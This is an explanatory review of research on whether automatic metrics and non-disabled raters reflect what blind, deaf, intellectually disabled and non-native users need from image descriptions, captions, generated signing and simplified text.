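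- **BLEU** measures what share of the description's words, or of its runs of two to four words, also appear in the references. It lowers the score of a description that is shorter than the references.
- **ROUGE-L** finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.
- **METEOR** matches single words, including synonyms and different forms of a word, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered or in a different order.

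An invented example shows what these calculations can miss. Suppose a picture of a park with a gazebo and a statue accompanies an article about sculpture. Someone who saw only the picture wrote the reference: "a white gazebo in a green park". Two systems describe the picture:

- Short: "a white gazebo in a park"
- Long: "a white gazebo with six open sides in a park beside a stone statue"

All six words of the short description appear in the reference. It is one word shorter than the reference, so the simplest version of BLEU multiplies its perfect score by exp(1 − 7/6), which gives 0.85. The long description has the same six matches among 14 words, so it scores 6/14, or 0.43. Its third "a" doesn't count as a match, because the reference has only two. The short description also scores higher on the other metrics.

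| Metric | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L, with precision and recall weighted equally | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| METEOR, original formula | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The long description contains everything in the short one and also mentions the statue, the subject of the article. Its extra words lower its score because they aren't in the reference. METEOR lowers it least because its formula weights how much of the reference the description covers more heavily than how many extra words it has. A second reference that mentioned the statue would narrow the gap.

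Kapur and Kreiss tested the metrics on the 68 descriptions that both sighted and BLV raters had rated for Kreiss and colleagues. They compared each description with the others of the same picture in the same article. Every metric correlated more strongly with sighted ratings than with BLV ratings, and its correlations with sighted ratings were more often statistically significant.

One likely reason is that none of the metrics' scores correlated significantly with the length of the description. The sighted raters were also indifferent to length. The references may be another reason, since they too came from crowdworkers who could see the pictures, but Kapur and Kreiss didn't test references by BLV people.

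Random error could explain part of the gap. Each BLV average came from only four ratings, while the sighted averages may well have come from more, since the 68 descriptions were the ones sighted people had rated most often. With less random error, the sighted averages would correlate better with almost any measure. Random error can't easily explain the result on length, though, because the BLV ratings correlated more strongly with length than the sighted ratings did. The metric study also reuses the earlier ratings, so it doesn't independently confirm that the groups differ.

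Context had mixed effects on how well the metrics agreed with raters. Kapur and Kreiss repeated the test with references for the same picture from all the articles it appeared in. This is closer to common practice, since most projects collect descriptions of pictures shown on their own. METEOR and ROUGE-L agreed less well with both BLV and sighted raters. The versions of BLEU that count runs of up to three or four words agreed less well with BLV raters but not with sighted ones. The versions that count only single words or pairs agreed better with both groups.

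Kreiss and colleagues tested CLIPScore, which measures how well a text matches a picture without using reference descriptions, and found no significant correlation with the ratings of either BLV or sighted raters. When they changed the formula to account for the article, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.20 with BLV raters' overall scores and from 0.14 to 0.33 with sighted raters who had seen the picture. The revised score still agreed better with the sighted raters.

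*Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) instead retrained the underlying model, CLIP, to favour texts that could replace a picture over captions meant to appear beside it. Scores from the versions that learned to do this correlated best with ratings from blind and low-vision (BLV) people.

A metric can also agree with BLV raters for a poor reason. Kreiss and colleagues tested SPURTS, which scores only the style of the text and ignores the picture. It correlated with BLV raters' overall scores but not with sighted raters'. Most of that agreement came from length, since SPURTS tends to score longer texts higher. A developer who chose SPURTS because it agreed with BLV users could end up with a system that writes long, false descriptions.

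### Do the differences persist with newer AI descriptions?

Most of the comparisons so far used descriptions written by people. In studies of AI descriptions since 2025, BLV people have reported what they want and what goes wrong, but sighted raters have rarely judged the same outputs. These studies can therefore show whether existing scores suit BLV users, but not precisely how sighted raters' judgments would differ.

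*How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied descriptions meant to help people get around. Eight blind and low-vision (BLV) people in South Korea took part over two rounds. In the first, six of them compared descriptions from small open models with versions that GPT-4o mini had revised. An interviewer explained each scene and a request that a BLV person might make there.

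Participants mostly preferred the small models' versions, though the researchers had expected the revisions to help. GPT-4o mini tended to add general warnings, such as watching out for cars or pedestrians. Participants found these redundant, but a sighted rater might well find them considerate. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of which current model BLV users would prefer, but a newer model could still add advice that its users don't need.

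The study also includes a small check on sighted people's judgement. GPT-4o mini wrote the requests, and 24 sighted annotators decided which ones a BLV person might plausibly make. BLV participants later found most of the approved requests plausible too. But they thought some simple ones were unlikely, such as "I want to cross the street", and said BLV people would rarely ask about colours. They also wanted requests to include the names of shops and buildings, which they use to find their way.

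Existing automatic metrics correlated poorly with these participants' ratings. PAC-S had a rank correlation of 0.56 with sighted people's judgements on a standard set of captions, but about −0.01 with BLV participants' overall ratings. The best existing metric reached only 0.10, and one that An and colleagues trained using what they learned from BLV participants did no better. The gap between the two PAC-S correlations doesn't measure how sighted and BLV people differ, because the BLV participants rated long navigation instructions and the sighted people rated ordinary captions. Participants who received the same questions also agreed with each other only 22% to 41% of the time, so no single score could have matched all of them closely.

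*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of captions that identify household products, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States who use AI to describe pictures. The most frequent problem they reported was accurate captions that left out critical information. This averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), compared with 3.2 for inaccurate captions and 2.7 for completely made-up ones. One user's app identified "beans" but not what kind, and another's read everything on a lipstick except the name of the colour.

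These complaints fit the earlier finding that BLV raters value detail. They may also overrepresent missing details relative to false ones, because a blind user can notice missing details more easily.

Garg and colleagues then tested four models on 1,859 photographs of products taken by blind and low-vision people. They had planned to use crowdworkers' captions as references, but the captions varied in detail and in whether they identified the product correctly. Scores based on word overlap would also have missed serious errors, since "a can of sliced peaches" shares four of its five words with "a can of sliced pears". One survey respondent's app had mistaken canned pears for peaches, to which her husband is very allergic.

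The researchers instead labelled each photograph with the product, brand and variety, because the survey had shown that users needed these details. They then checked every caption by hand. A caption had to give the important details and contain no error that changed the meaning.

| Model | Correct on clear photographs | Correct on poor photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% |
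| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% |

The poor photographs were blurred, rotated, badly framed or otherwise flawed, but people could still recognise the products in them. Testing only clear photographs would have made the models look much more reliable than they are for BLV users, who often can't tell that a photograph is blurred or cuts off the label. Newer models probably score higher, but the study's method should remain useful because BLV people helped decide what counts as a good caption and sighted people checked whether each caption met that standard.

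Research on audio description, the spoken narration of what happens in a video, uses sighted raters and blind or low-vision participants in a similar way. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) had eight sighted raters check qualities such as the descriptions' accuracy and timing. Seven blind or low-vision participants judged qualities such as how clear and satisfying the result was to listen to. The two groups took part in separate studies, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

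Venugopalan and colleagues also had an LLM judge compare AI descriptions with professional ones. Its clarity scores correlated at 0.45 with ratings from sighted people and 0.39 with ratings from blind and low-vision people. For descriptiveness, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.34. Unlike scores from the older word-overlap metrics, the judge's scores did not clearly match sighted ratings more closely, though the samples were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

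When the judge used a professional description as its reference, its accuracy scores correlated negatively with the accuracy ratings of blind and low-vision listeners (−0.26). Venugopalan and colleagues attribute this to the judge marking down correct details that the professional hadn't mentioned, and to listeners who can't see the video judging accuracy by whether the narration is plausible and consistent. When the judge used the video itself instead, the correlation was +0.24. Neither figure is statistically significant, but for descriptiveness the same change raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.58.

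### Do BLV people want longer descriptions?

The newer studies don't support a general rule that longer descriptions are better. All six participants in An and colleagues' first round said that concise descriptions work well, and some complained about long-winded instructions. But of the qualities they rated, having enough information was the most strongly linked to their overall rating. They wanted short descriptions that still included necessary details, such as directions and distances.

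Preferences also differed between individuals. In the second round, four people chose between shorter and more detailed versions of three descriptions. One always chose the shorter version, while the others' choices varied by description. For one scene, one person wanted the extra information because it helped them to be careful, while another found the short version easier to remember.

How the description is used probably explains much of the conflict with Kreiss and colleagues' result. Someone reading a Wikipedia article can take their time over a 25-word description and easily take in another sentence, but someone who is walking has to remember the instructions and listen for traffic. In a video, a long description may also overlap with the speech. Several of Venugopalan and colleagues' participants preferred the AI's denser descriptions for action or travel videos but the professionals'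 more concise ones for video blogs with a lot of talking.

Descriptions that follow professional guidelines aren't necessarily the ones blind and low-vision (BLV) people prefer. *AD4EDU* (Psychias and Gao, 2026) compiled 45 rules for describing university lectures, mostly from existing accessibility standards. Four BLV raters then chose between the descriptions in 400 pairs. In many pairs, the descriptions differed in only one respect, such as style or length, and only one of them followed the relevant rule. The raters' choices departed from the rules most notably on length.

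The length rule limits a description to what fits in the lecturer's pauses, which typically lasted only half a second. But the raters heard each description without the lecture, so they didn't experience the interruption that the rule is meant to prevent. Their preferences might have been closer to the rule if they had been trying to follow the lecturer at the same time.

Telling sighted raters to favour longer descriptions would therefore be a poor correction, because it might help with pictures in articles but make walking directions worse. Giving raters more detailed guidance may work better. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) used the judgements of six blind and low-vision people to write guidelines for a larger group of sighted annotators. The Sightation dataset of diagram descriptions also draws on sighted people's feedback.

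Such guidelines can pass on preferences that most users share, but not every user will share them. After several of An and colleagues' participants asked for a consistent format, the researchers tried a template with an overview first, then the main obstacles, then step-by-step actions. Three of the four people in the second round mostly or always preferred it. The fourth deliberately chose descriptions without it because the template sounded unnatural when read aloud.

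## Do caption scores reflect what deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers experience?

Software or trained assessors usually score captions for accuracy, so the main risk is that the scoring method doesn't match what deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) viewers need. The common scores match viewers' ratings fairly well for broadcast captions and less well for automatic ones. They also don't measure delay, which viewers strongly dislike. Few studies have compared DHH and hearing people's ratings of the same captions.

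### How the scores work

The most common score, *word error rate* (WER), compares a caption with a correct transcript of the speech. Suppose the transcript has N words. If the caption has S wrong words in place of right ones (substitutions), leaves out D words (deletions) and adds I words that nobody spoke (insertions), then:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a newsreader says, "The mayor is not closing the bridge tonight." One caption leaves out the second "the", and another leaves out "not". Each has one deletion in eight words, so both have a word error rate (WER) of 12.5%, even though the second reverses the meaning.

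Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, proposed a score called ACE (Automated-Caption Evaluation), which weights each error by its likely harm:

impact = 0.65 × unpredictability + 0.35 × difference in meaning

Unpredictability is a language model's estimate of how hard it is to guess the correct word from the words around it. The difference in meaning is small when a caption has "request" instead of "requested" and large when it has "launch" instead of "college". When a caption omits a word, there is nothing to compare with the correct word, so ACE sets the difference at 0.05 for each letter in the missing word.

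In the example, "the" and "not" both have three letters, so both get 0.15 for difference in meaning. But "the" is easy to guess before "bridge", while the word before "closing" could be "not", "now" or "still". If their unpredictability were 0.2 and 0.6, the impacts would be 0.18 and 0.44. ACE therefore penalises the loss of "not" more heavily because the word is harder to guess, not because its loss reverses the meaning. In "do not touch the wire", "not" is easier to guess, so ACE would penalise its loss less, even though a viewer who reads "do touch the wire" has no sign that a word is missing.

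A sentence's ACE score is the impact of its worst error, adjusted for sentence length and the number of errors. The later version, ACE2, uses a neural language model to estimate each word's importance in context.

In NER (number, edition and recognition), trained human assessors check the captions against the programme for edits that change the meaning and for misrecognised words, such as "flour" for "flower". They grade each error by severity, and would probably treat the missing "the" as minor at most and the missing "not" as major. The result is a score out of 100, and 98 or more counts as good. NER also covers punctuation, speaker labels and descriptions of sounds, which WER and ACE2 leave out. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Canada have adopted it. Assessors have to hear the programme, so many deaf viewers couldn't do this job.

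### Scores built on users' judgements

The idea of asking caption users which errors matter is older than ACE. *Caption Viewer Survey*, a page from the US Described and Captioned Media Program (DCMP), describes a 2010 project that showed users samples of errors in live TV news captions. Their answers became the basis of a weighted version of WER.

Kafle and Huenerfauth built an automatic score using an earlier experiment in which 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people answered questions about passages containing speech-recognition errors. They set a weight in the score's formula to 0.65, the value that best predicted how well participants understood the sentences with errors.

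In a test of ACE, 30 DHH participants rated 45 pairs of captions for a simulated business meeting. The two captions in each pair had the same WER but different ACE scores. On a ten-point scale from "useless" to "useful", participants rated the caption with the better ACE score higher, by a median of 2.5 points. This is good evidence that captions with the same error rate can differ greatly in how useful they are to DHH readers.

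ACE also correlated with the ratings significantly better than WER did, but the test favoured ACE because every caption had a WER between 25% and 30%, which gave WER little chance to separate good captions from bad ones. Participants also saw the correct transcript above the captions. DHH viewers don't normally have one, so the participants were closer to the position of hearing viewers, who can check captions against the speech.

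### How well the scores match viewers' ratings

The largest test is by Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* They recruited 216 regular caption users in the United States and showed them clips from a pool of 70 recorded from live TV, including news, sport and talk shows. Each clip had four versions:

- the broadcast captions with their original delay, typically 7 to 12 seconds
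- the broadcast captions synchronised with the sound
- captions from speech-recognition software, synchronised with the sound
- the same automatic captions with an average delay of two seconds

People probably produced most of the broadcast captions, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. Each participant rated 16 clips, four per version, and 86 participants came back to rate 16 more. After each clip, they scored the captions' quality and how much they had understood, both from 1 to 7. They could turn the sound on or off and change the captions' size, colour and position.

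The table shows each score's average and its correlation with viewers' quality ratings when the captions had no delay. A good match with the ratings gives a negative correlation for WER and ACE2, where lower scores are better, and a positive one for NER, where higher scores are better.

| Score | Average, broadcast | Average, automatic | Correlation, broadcast | Correlation, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
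| WER | 33.8% | 17.2% | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | 0.67 | 0.52 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

All three scores distinguished good captions from bad ones much better for broadcast captions than for automatic ones. The correlation for WER fell partly because WER varied less among automatic captions, but the standard adjustment for this would lower the broadcast correlation only from 0.69 to about 0.56, still above the 0.39 for automatic captions. Reduced variation can't explain the drop for NER, because NER scores varied more among automatic captions.

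The scores were also misleading about how the two kinds of caption compare. Automatic captions had about half the WER of broadcast captions, yet viewers rated them almost the same, at 5.20 and 5.09. WER would therefore support some broadcasters' argument that automatic captions are at least as accurate as human ones, even though viewers barely noticed a benefit. Broadcast captions scored slightly better on NER. Many of the NER errors in automatic captions were missing speaker labels and faulty punctuation, which viewers may mind less than the assessors' rules imply.

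Weighting errors by their importance didn't help much on television. The earlier *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) found stronger correlations for ACE2 (−0.63 and −0.53 for two display styles) than for WER (−0.36 and −0.44). But each clip's average came from only about eight ratings, compared with about 17 in Thompson and colleagues' study, where ACE2 had no advantage. The weighted version of WER correlated with plain WER at 0.96, so it ranked clips almost identically, probably because a clip with more errors usually has more serious ones too. Weighting matters more when two captions have the same number of errors, as in Kafle and Huenerfauth's pairs.

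### What the scores leave out

Adding a delay doesn't change the words, so it doesn't change any of the three scores. But it lowered viewers' ratings of the broadcast captions from 5.09 to 3.66, and the drop tended to be larger for clips with longer delays. Even the two-second delay lowered ratings of the automatic captions from 5.20 to 4.81. With delays like those on real television, viewers rated automatic captions more than a point higher than broadcast captions, although their NER scores were slightly lower. Several participants said they would rather have captions with mistakes than late ones.

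WER and ACE2 also exclude descriptions of sounds. *CapTune* (Huang, de Lacerda Pataca and colleagues, 2025) analysed 51 online posts by DHH viewers about these descriptions and found conflicting preferences. Some viewers relied on music captions to know whether a scene was happy or threatening. Another poster described a profoundly deaf acquaintance who saw no reason to care about "dramatic music". A score could reward correct descriptions of sounds, but no single standard for how many to include would suit all these viewers.

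### Do hearing viewers rate captions differently?

Arroyo Chavez and colleagues made the most direct comparison, with 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers and 17 hearing viewers. They took 36 clips from four TV programmes and gave each one live TV captions and captions from two professional companies that had time to correct their work. They removed nearly all of the caption delay and kept the sound on.

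Hearing viewers and deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) viewers mostly agreed. Both groups rated the live captions significantly lower for quality than either company's professional captions, and both reported understanding less with them. After correction for multiple tests, the groups differed significantly only on whether the captions had too many errors. Hearing viewers judged the live captions much more harshly on this question, relative to the professional ones, than DHH viewers did. They could hear the words and so had a better chance of noticing mistakes. Hearing raters used in place of DHH viewers might therefore rank captions in a similar order but exaggerate how much errors bother DHH viewers. With only 17 hearing participants, however, the study could easily have missed other differences.

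Deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) viewers' reports aren't a reliable count of caption errors. In a pilot study, 22 DHH people watched clips without sound. Four of the clips had professional captions that the researchers used as the correct transcript, yet for two of these, half of the participants reported errors. Hearing people are better placed to find mistakes in captions, while DHH viewers are better placed to judge how much those mistakes matter.

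In Thompson and colleagues' study, 28 participants (13%) identified as hearing, so the ratings behind its correlations don't come only from deaf and hard-of-hearing people. All the participants used captions regularly, so the hearing ones were arguably target users too, and they were too few to account for the main results. The researchers compared the hearing participants' ratings with those of 126 deaf and 57 hard-of-hearing participants. Delay bothered both hearing and hard-of-hearing viewers more than deaf viewers. Hard-of-hearing viewers were the harshest, rating delayed broadcast captions about two points lower than synchronised ones. The likely reason is that people who can hear some of the speech notice when the captions lag behind it.

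A panel of deaf raters could therefore be a poor substitute for hard-of-hearing viewers in judging delay, even though researchers often treat the two as one group. The results may also not hold for deaf people who read English less fluently, because 87% of the participants reported high proficiency. Some less fluent readers might prefer simplified captions.

### Who can judge generated sign language?

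Some systems translate text into signing, performed by an animated figure or a realistic synthetic person. Sign languages have their own vocabulary and grammar, and signers convey part of the meaning through facial expressions and head movements. A hearing person who doesn't sign can judge whether the figure moves smoothly and looks real, but not whether it has made the right sign or whether its facial expression fits the sentence.

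Researchers mostly use formulas to score generated signing. Jiang, Leong and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent systems in *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* and noted only brief human evaluations in a few of the papers. One common method measures how far the generated figure's joints are from those of a recorded signer. Another, called back-translation, uses software to translate the signing into text and compares the result with the original, often using the same word-overlap scores that work poorly for image descriptions meant for blind readers. *SiLVERScore* (2025) argues that back-translation suits a visual language badly and introduces errors.

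Jiang and colleagues compared such scores with deaf evaluators' ratings of three systems in three pairs of spoken and signed languages. The most consistent score was a variant of back-translation that calculates how probable the original text is given the signing, without translating the signing back into text. Joint distances could do about as well after careful tuning. The study tested formulas, so it can't show how hearing people's ratings would differ from deaf people's.

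Lakhal and Bowden (2025), in *Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling*, had five native interpreters of British Sign Language score videos from three systems on a scale of 1 to 10 for how real they looked and how accurately they conveyed the message. The table also gives an automatic measure of each system's similarity to real video, where 1 is a perfect match.

| System | Similarity to real video | Realism | Accuracy of signing |
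|---|---|---|---|
| PENet | 0.73 | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| AnimateAnyone | 0.80 | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| Lakhal and Bowden's system | 0.86 | 4.07 | 5.47 |

AnimateAnyone scored higher than PENet on realism, both with the interpreters and on the automatic measure, but its signing was less accurate. Raters who could judge only realism would probably have chosen the worse system. Lakhal and Bowden conclude that what appeals to non-signers doesn't match what is accurate, but they base this on the automatic image scores, and no non-signers took part. They also don't say whether the interpreters were deaf. Hearing interpreters can be fluent enough to judge accuracy, but they may differ from deaf viewers in which signing they find easy or pleasant to follow.

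Judging by smoothness can also exaggerate how much better one system is, even when it ranks the systems correctly. In *SignGPT* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), 12 Deaf users of American Sign Language rated two systems' signed replies to 1,000 signed questions. SignGPT averaged 4.35 out of 5 for smooth movement and 3.67 for giving an appropriate answer. The older system, MotionGPT, averaged 1.26 and 2.71. A non-signer who judged by smoothness would probably have picked the better system, but would have seen a gap of about three points when the gap in how appropriate the answers were was about one.

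## Do fluent native speakers misjudge text written for less fluent readers?

Fluent native speakers often misjudge text written for less fluent readers. They notice when a professional has made a hard text much easier, but they can miss smaller improvements that matter to less fluent readers. Clumsy wording also seems to put them off more than it does less fluent readers. Native speakers and learners disagree about which words are difficult, and learners disagree with each other. But most of this evidence comes from asking each group what it finds hard. Researchers have rarely had native speakers rate a text on learners' behalf and then checked the ratings with learners.

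### Readers with and without intellectual disabilities

Säuberli, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) had both kinds of reader judge the same texts in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*. They recruited 18 people from an Austrian educational programme for people with intellectual disabilities, and a control group of 18 people without them, mostly current or former students. Everyone read 12 German texts on a tablet, each in one of three versions: the original, a simplification by trained experts or an automatic simplification. Six people from each group read each version of a text.

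After reading a text, participants rated it from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). The text then reappeared with four multiple-choice questions, one about its main topic and three about details. The app also recorded how fast people read and how long they spent on each question. The researchers wrote the questions without looking at the automatic versions, which sometimes left out the answer. They therefore dropped nine of the 48 questions from the automatic versions' results, so the scores measure only how well people understood the information the software kept.

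Readers with intellectual disabilities answered 47.5% of the questions correctly, and the control group answered 92.8% correctly. Random guessing would give about 25%. Nobody in the control group made a mistake on 25 of the 48 questions, so that group's answers to those questions couldn't show whether one version was clearer than another.

To separate the effect of the version from everything else, Säuberli and colleagues used a Rasch model, a standard tool in language testing:

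P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + a − q − v)))

Here m is a constant, a is the reader's ability, q is the difficulty of the question and v is the difficulty of the version. In the control group, v was lower for the expert versions than for the originals, by somewhere between 0.15 and 1.61. A reader with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly from the original would therefore have a 91% to 98% chance with the expert version.

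| Measure | Readers with intellectual disabilities | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Most with expert versions, fewest with originals, but the differences were small | Most with expert versions; automatic versions probably slightly worse than originals |
| Difficulty ratings | Automatic versions slightly easier than originals | Expert versions much easier than originals; automatic versions no easier |
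| Time to answer | Slightly shorter with expert versions; automatic versions the same as originals | Longest with automatic versions |
| Reading speed | Fastest with originals, probably because people skipped them | Slowest with automatic versions |

A developer who relied on the control group's ratings would conclude that the software hadn't helped, although the intended readers' ratings suggest that it helped a little. The researchers were 90% confident that the intended readers found the automatic versions easier than the originals, but these readers did only modestly better on the comprehension questions with the automatic versions.

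The intended readers' ratings weren't a reliable standard either. Of the four measures, they distinguished the expert versions from the originals least reliably, even though the experts followed guidelines that others had checked with such readers. The readers' abilities varied widely, and the researchers kept the rating instructions short to avoid tiring them. Some readers also lost interest and stopped reading, as shown by reading speeds that reached thousands of words per minute, so their ratings may have been partly random. On average, the readers with intellectual disabilities appeared to read 203 words per minute, compared with 168 for the control group.

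Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the control group may have been more sensitive to errors of grammar and meaning in the automatic versions. Familiarity with simplified German may also explain the disagreement. Twelve of the readers with intellectual disabilities read it at least once a month, compared with six in the control group, and the automatic versions looked like the texts these readers were used to. The wording of the questions may have suited the automatic versions less well, but that can't easily explain the ratings, because people rated each text before they saw its questions.

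The software was a fine-tuned version of mBART, which predates current language models, and Säuberli and colleagues expected newer models to do better. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how the two groups judge text than of how well automatic simplification works now.

Experts' ideas of what is difficult can be wrong too. Säuberli and colleagues describe a study by Bock and Lange, who tested 28 people with intellectual disabilities on features of German supposedly too hard for them. Negation and personal pronouns caused hardly any problems. An expert who marked a text down for using "not" would be penalising something many of these readers can handle.

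### Clumsy wording and stronger readers

Research with deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) adults, whose reading skills vary widely, fits the idea that stronger readers react more to bad wording. In *Methods for Evaluating the Fluency of Automatically Simplified Texts*, Alonzo, Trussell and colleagues gave DHH adults texts of varying fluency. Only people with higher literacy rated the less fluent texts as harder to read or understand.

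People with lower literacy did notice the problem when the researchers asked about grammar. They also read the more and less fluent texts at different speeds, so awkward language may take weaker readers some extra effort even when they don't rate the text as harder.

A fluent rater who gives a simplified text one overall score may mark it down for awkwardness that the intended readers would mostly ignore. Errors that change the meaning are more serious, because a less fluent reader may not notice them.

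### Fluent readers can miss a difference in difficulty

Alonzo, Dingman and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Complexity of Simplified Texts*, tested which measures distinguish easy texts from hard ones. They analysed results from 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing (DHH) adults, split into halves by reading skill. The upper half averaged 101 on a test with a US average of 100, and the lower half averaged 75. Because the upper half read about as well as the general public, the study is useful for seeing how literacy affects people's judgments.

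Each participant read six science news articles, two at each of three levels. Human editors had rewritten the originals to make the middle and easiest versions. A standard formula put the easiest versions at US school grade 4, the middle versions at grade 9 and the originals at grade 12. The table shows which levels each measure could distinguish.

| Measure | Lower-literacy readers | Higher-literacy readers |
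|---|---|---|
| "This text was easy to read" | Easiest from both others | Easiest from hardest |
| "I was able to understand this text well" | Easiest from both others | None |
| Readers' guess at their own quiz score | Easiest from hardest | None |
| Quiz questions in simple language | Easiest from hardest | None |
| Quiz questions in harder language | None | None |
| Reading speed | None | None |

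Among lower-literacy readers, 89% agreed that the easiest versions were easy to read, compared with 69% for the middle versions and about 48% for the hardest. Among higher-literacy readers, the figures were 85%, about 81% and 65%. By these figures, if a system rewrote a grade 9 text (the middle level) as a grade 4 text (the easiest), the share of readers who find it easy would rise by 20 percentage points in the lower-literacy group but only about four in the higher-literacy group. A panel of higher-literacy readers could easily miss that improvement or, by chance, rank the two texts in the wrong order.

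With 27 people in each half, the study could have missed some real differences. No measure showed a difference between the middle and hardest levels, even among weaker readers.

The quiz results also show how fluent researchers can spoil a comprehension test. A reader who understands the article may still not understand the question. For example, one question asked what was true about an animal, and its harder version asked about the animal's "physical composition". The harder questions didn't distinguish even the easiest articles from the hardest.

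Alonzo and colleagues also describe an earlier study of health texts that included both DHH and hearing readers. Comprehension scores differed significantly between easier and harder texts only for the DHH readers, who had lower health literacy. If the researchers had tested only hearing readers, they would have found no significant benefit from simpler text.

### Guessing which words a learner will find hard

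Much of the evidence on non-native speakers concerns single words and short phrases. Software that simplifies text often starts by deciding which words to replace. *A Report on the Complex Word Identification Shared Task 2018* (Yimam, Biemann and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which twelve teams built systems to predict which words are hard for non-native speakers.

The English data came from 183 workers on Mechanical Turk, 134 native speakers and 49 non-native speakers. Each worker read a passage of five to ten sentences and highlighted up to ten difficult words or phrases. Workers were told to imagine a reader such as a child, a language learner or someone with a reading impairment. So even the non-native workers were guessing what someone else would find difficult, and one might have pictured a child while another pictured an adult learner.

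Workers also had a financial reason to agree with each other. In *CWIG3G2*, Yimam, Štajner and colleagues (2017) doubled a worker's pay if at least half of the worker's choices matched other workers' choices. They meant the bonus to encourage careful reading, but it rewarded workers for guessing correctly about other workers, not about learners.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a worker thinks that learners will struggle with one rare word, "ubiquitous", and two phrases made of common words, "put up with" and "make do". The worker expects a 90% chance that other people will mark the rare word and a 20% chance for each phrase. The worker earns the bonus if at least two of the three choices match. If the matches are independent, the honest choices have a 33% chance of earning it. Choosing three rare words instead, each with a 90% chance of a match, would raise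 that to 97%.

The researchers then selected for agreement a second time. About 15 people from each group completed each passage, and the researchers kept the ten from each group who agreed most with the others. This may have removed careless workers, but it could also have removed careful ones whose ideas about what learners find hard were unusual but correct. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Gooding and Tragut, 2022) argues that the bonus and the imagined reader make the data less valid as a measure of difficulty.

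The competition's answer key further weakened the link with non-native speakers. In the yes-or-no version of the task, a word counted as difficult if even one of the 20 workers had marked it, so a single native speaker's guess about a child could put a word in the key for non-native adults. On professional news text, the best system scored 0.87 out of 1 against this key. Software can therefore reproduce the workers' choices fairly well, but the score doesn't show that learners struggle with those words.

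### Where native and non-native workers differed

In professional news, 70% of the chosen words and phrases were marked by at least one native and one non-native worker. The figure was 77% in amateur news and Wikipedia articles. Yimam and colleagues take this limited overlap as a sign that the groups may have different needs, but it would fall short of 100% even if the groups were identical. If two randomly picked workers out of the 20 mark a word, the chance that one is native and the other isn't is only 53%.

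In their other, more informative test, Yimam and colleagues trained systems on one group's choices and checked how well the systems predicted each group's choices. The table shows how well they predicted non-native workers' choices. The scores, out of 100, reflect both how many of the difficult words a system found and how many of the words it flagged were difficult.

| Type of text | Trained on native workers' choices | Trained on non-native workers' choices |
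|---|---|---|
| Professional news | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| Amateur news | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| Wikipedia | 64.9 | 70.3 |

Native speakers were a passable substitute for non-native speakers. Their choices were about as useful for professional news, but about four and five points worse for the other two types of text. The gap might have been larger if the non-native workers had marked the words they didn't know, with no reward for matching anyone else.

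The groups also differed in the kinds of phrase they marked. Kochmar, Gooding and Shardlow (2020), in *Detecting Multiword Expression Type Helps Lexical Complexity Assessment*, sorted the phrases in the same data by type. On average, 15.6% of native workers marked a given compound, such as "property sector", compared with 9.8% of non-native workers. Non-native workers were more likely to mark verbs paired with a particular small word, such as "close down" or "morph into". Both words in "close down" are so common that a native speaker may not think of the phrase as difficult.

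Some individual disagreements were much larger. "Edit warring" is a Wikipedia term for editors repeatedly undoing each other's changes. Eight of the ten non-native workers marked it as difficult, but only three of the ten native workers did.

### Learners differ from each other

Learners at different levels need different words simplified. Gooding and Tragut asked 1,225 people who used English as a second language whether they could confidently define each of 45 words. They trained a small model of each person's knowledge on that person's first 23 answers, then tested it on the other 22. They compared it with a group rule that treated a word as difficult if more than 10% of people at the same level couldn't define it. A score of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

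| Self-reported level of English | Personal model | Group rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Advanced | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Near native | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Native | 0.76 | 0.75 |

For the strongest readers, the group rule worked almost as well as a personal model, but for intermediate readers it was clearly worse. Gooding and Tragut conclude that word knowledge varies more among weaker readers. The 10% threshold may exaggerate this, because a word that 15% of intermediate readers don't know counts as difficult for all of them. The answers are also self-reported, and learners sometimes think they can define a word when they can't.

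What a system should write can depend on the reader's level. Gooding and Tragut ran simplification software on a sentence about cuts in public expenditure that would exacerbate a situation. With models of near-native readers, the software changed nothing. With models of advanced readers, it replaced "expenditure" with "spending", and with models of intermediate readers, it also replaced "exacerbate" with "worsen". A near-native rater might well consider both changes unnecessary.

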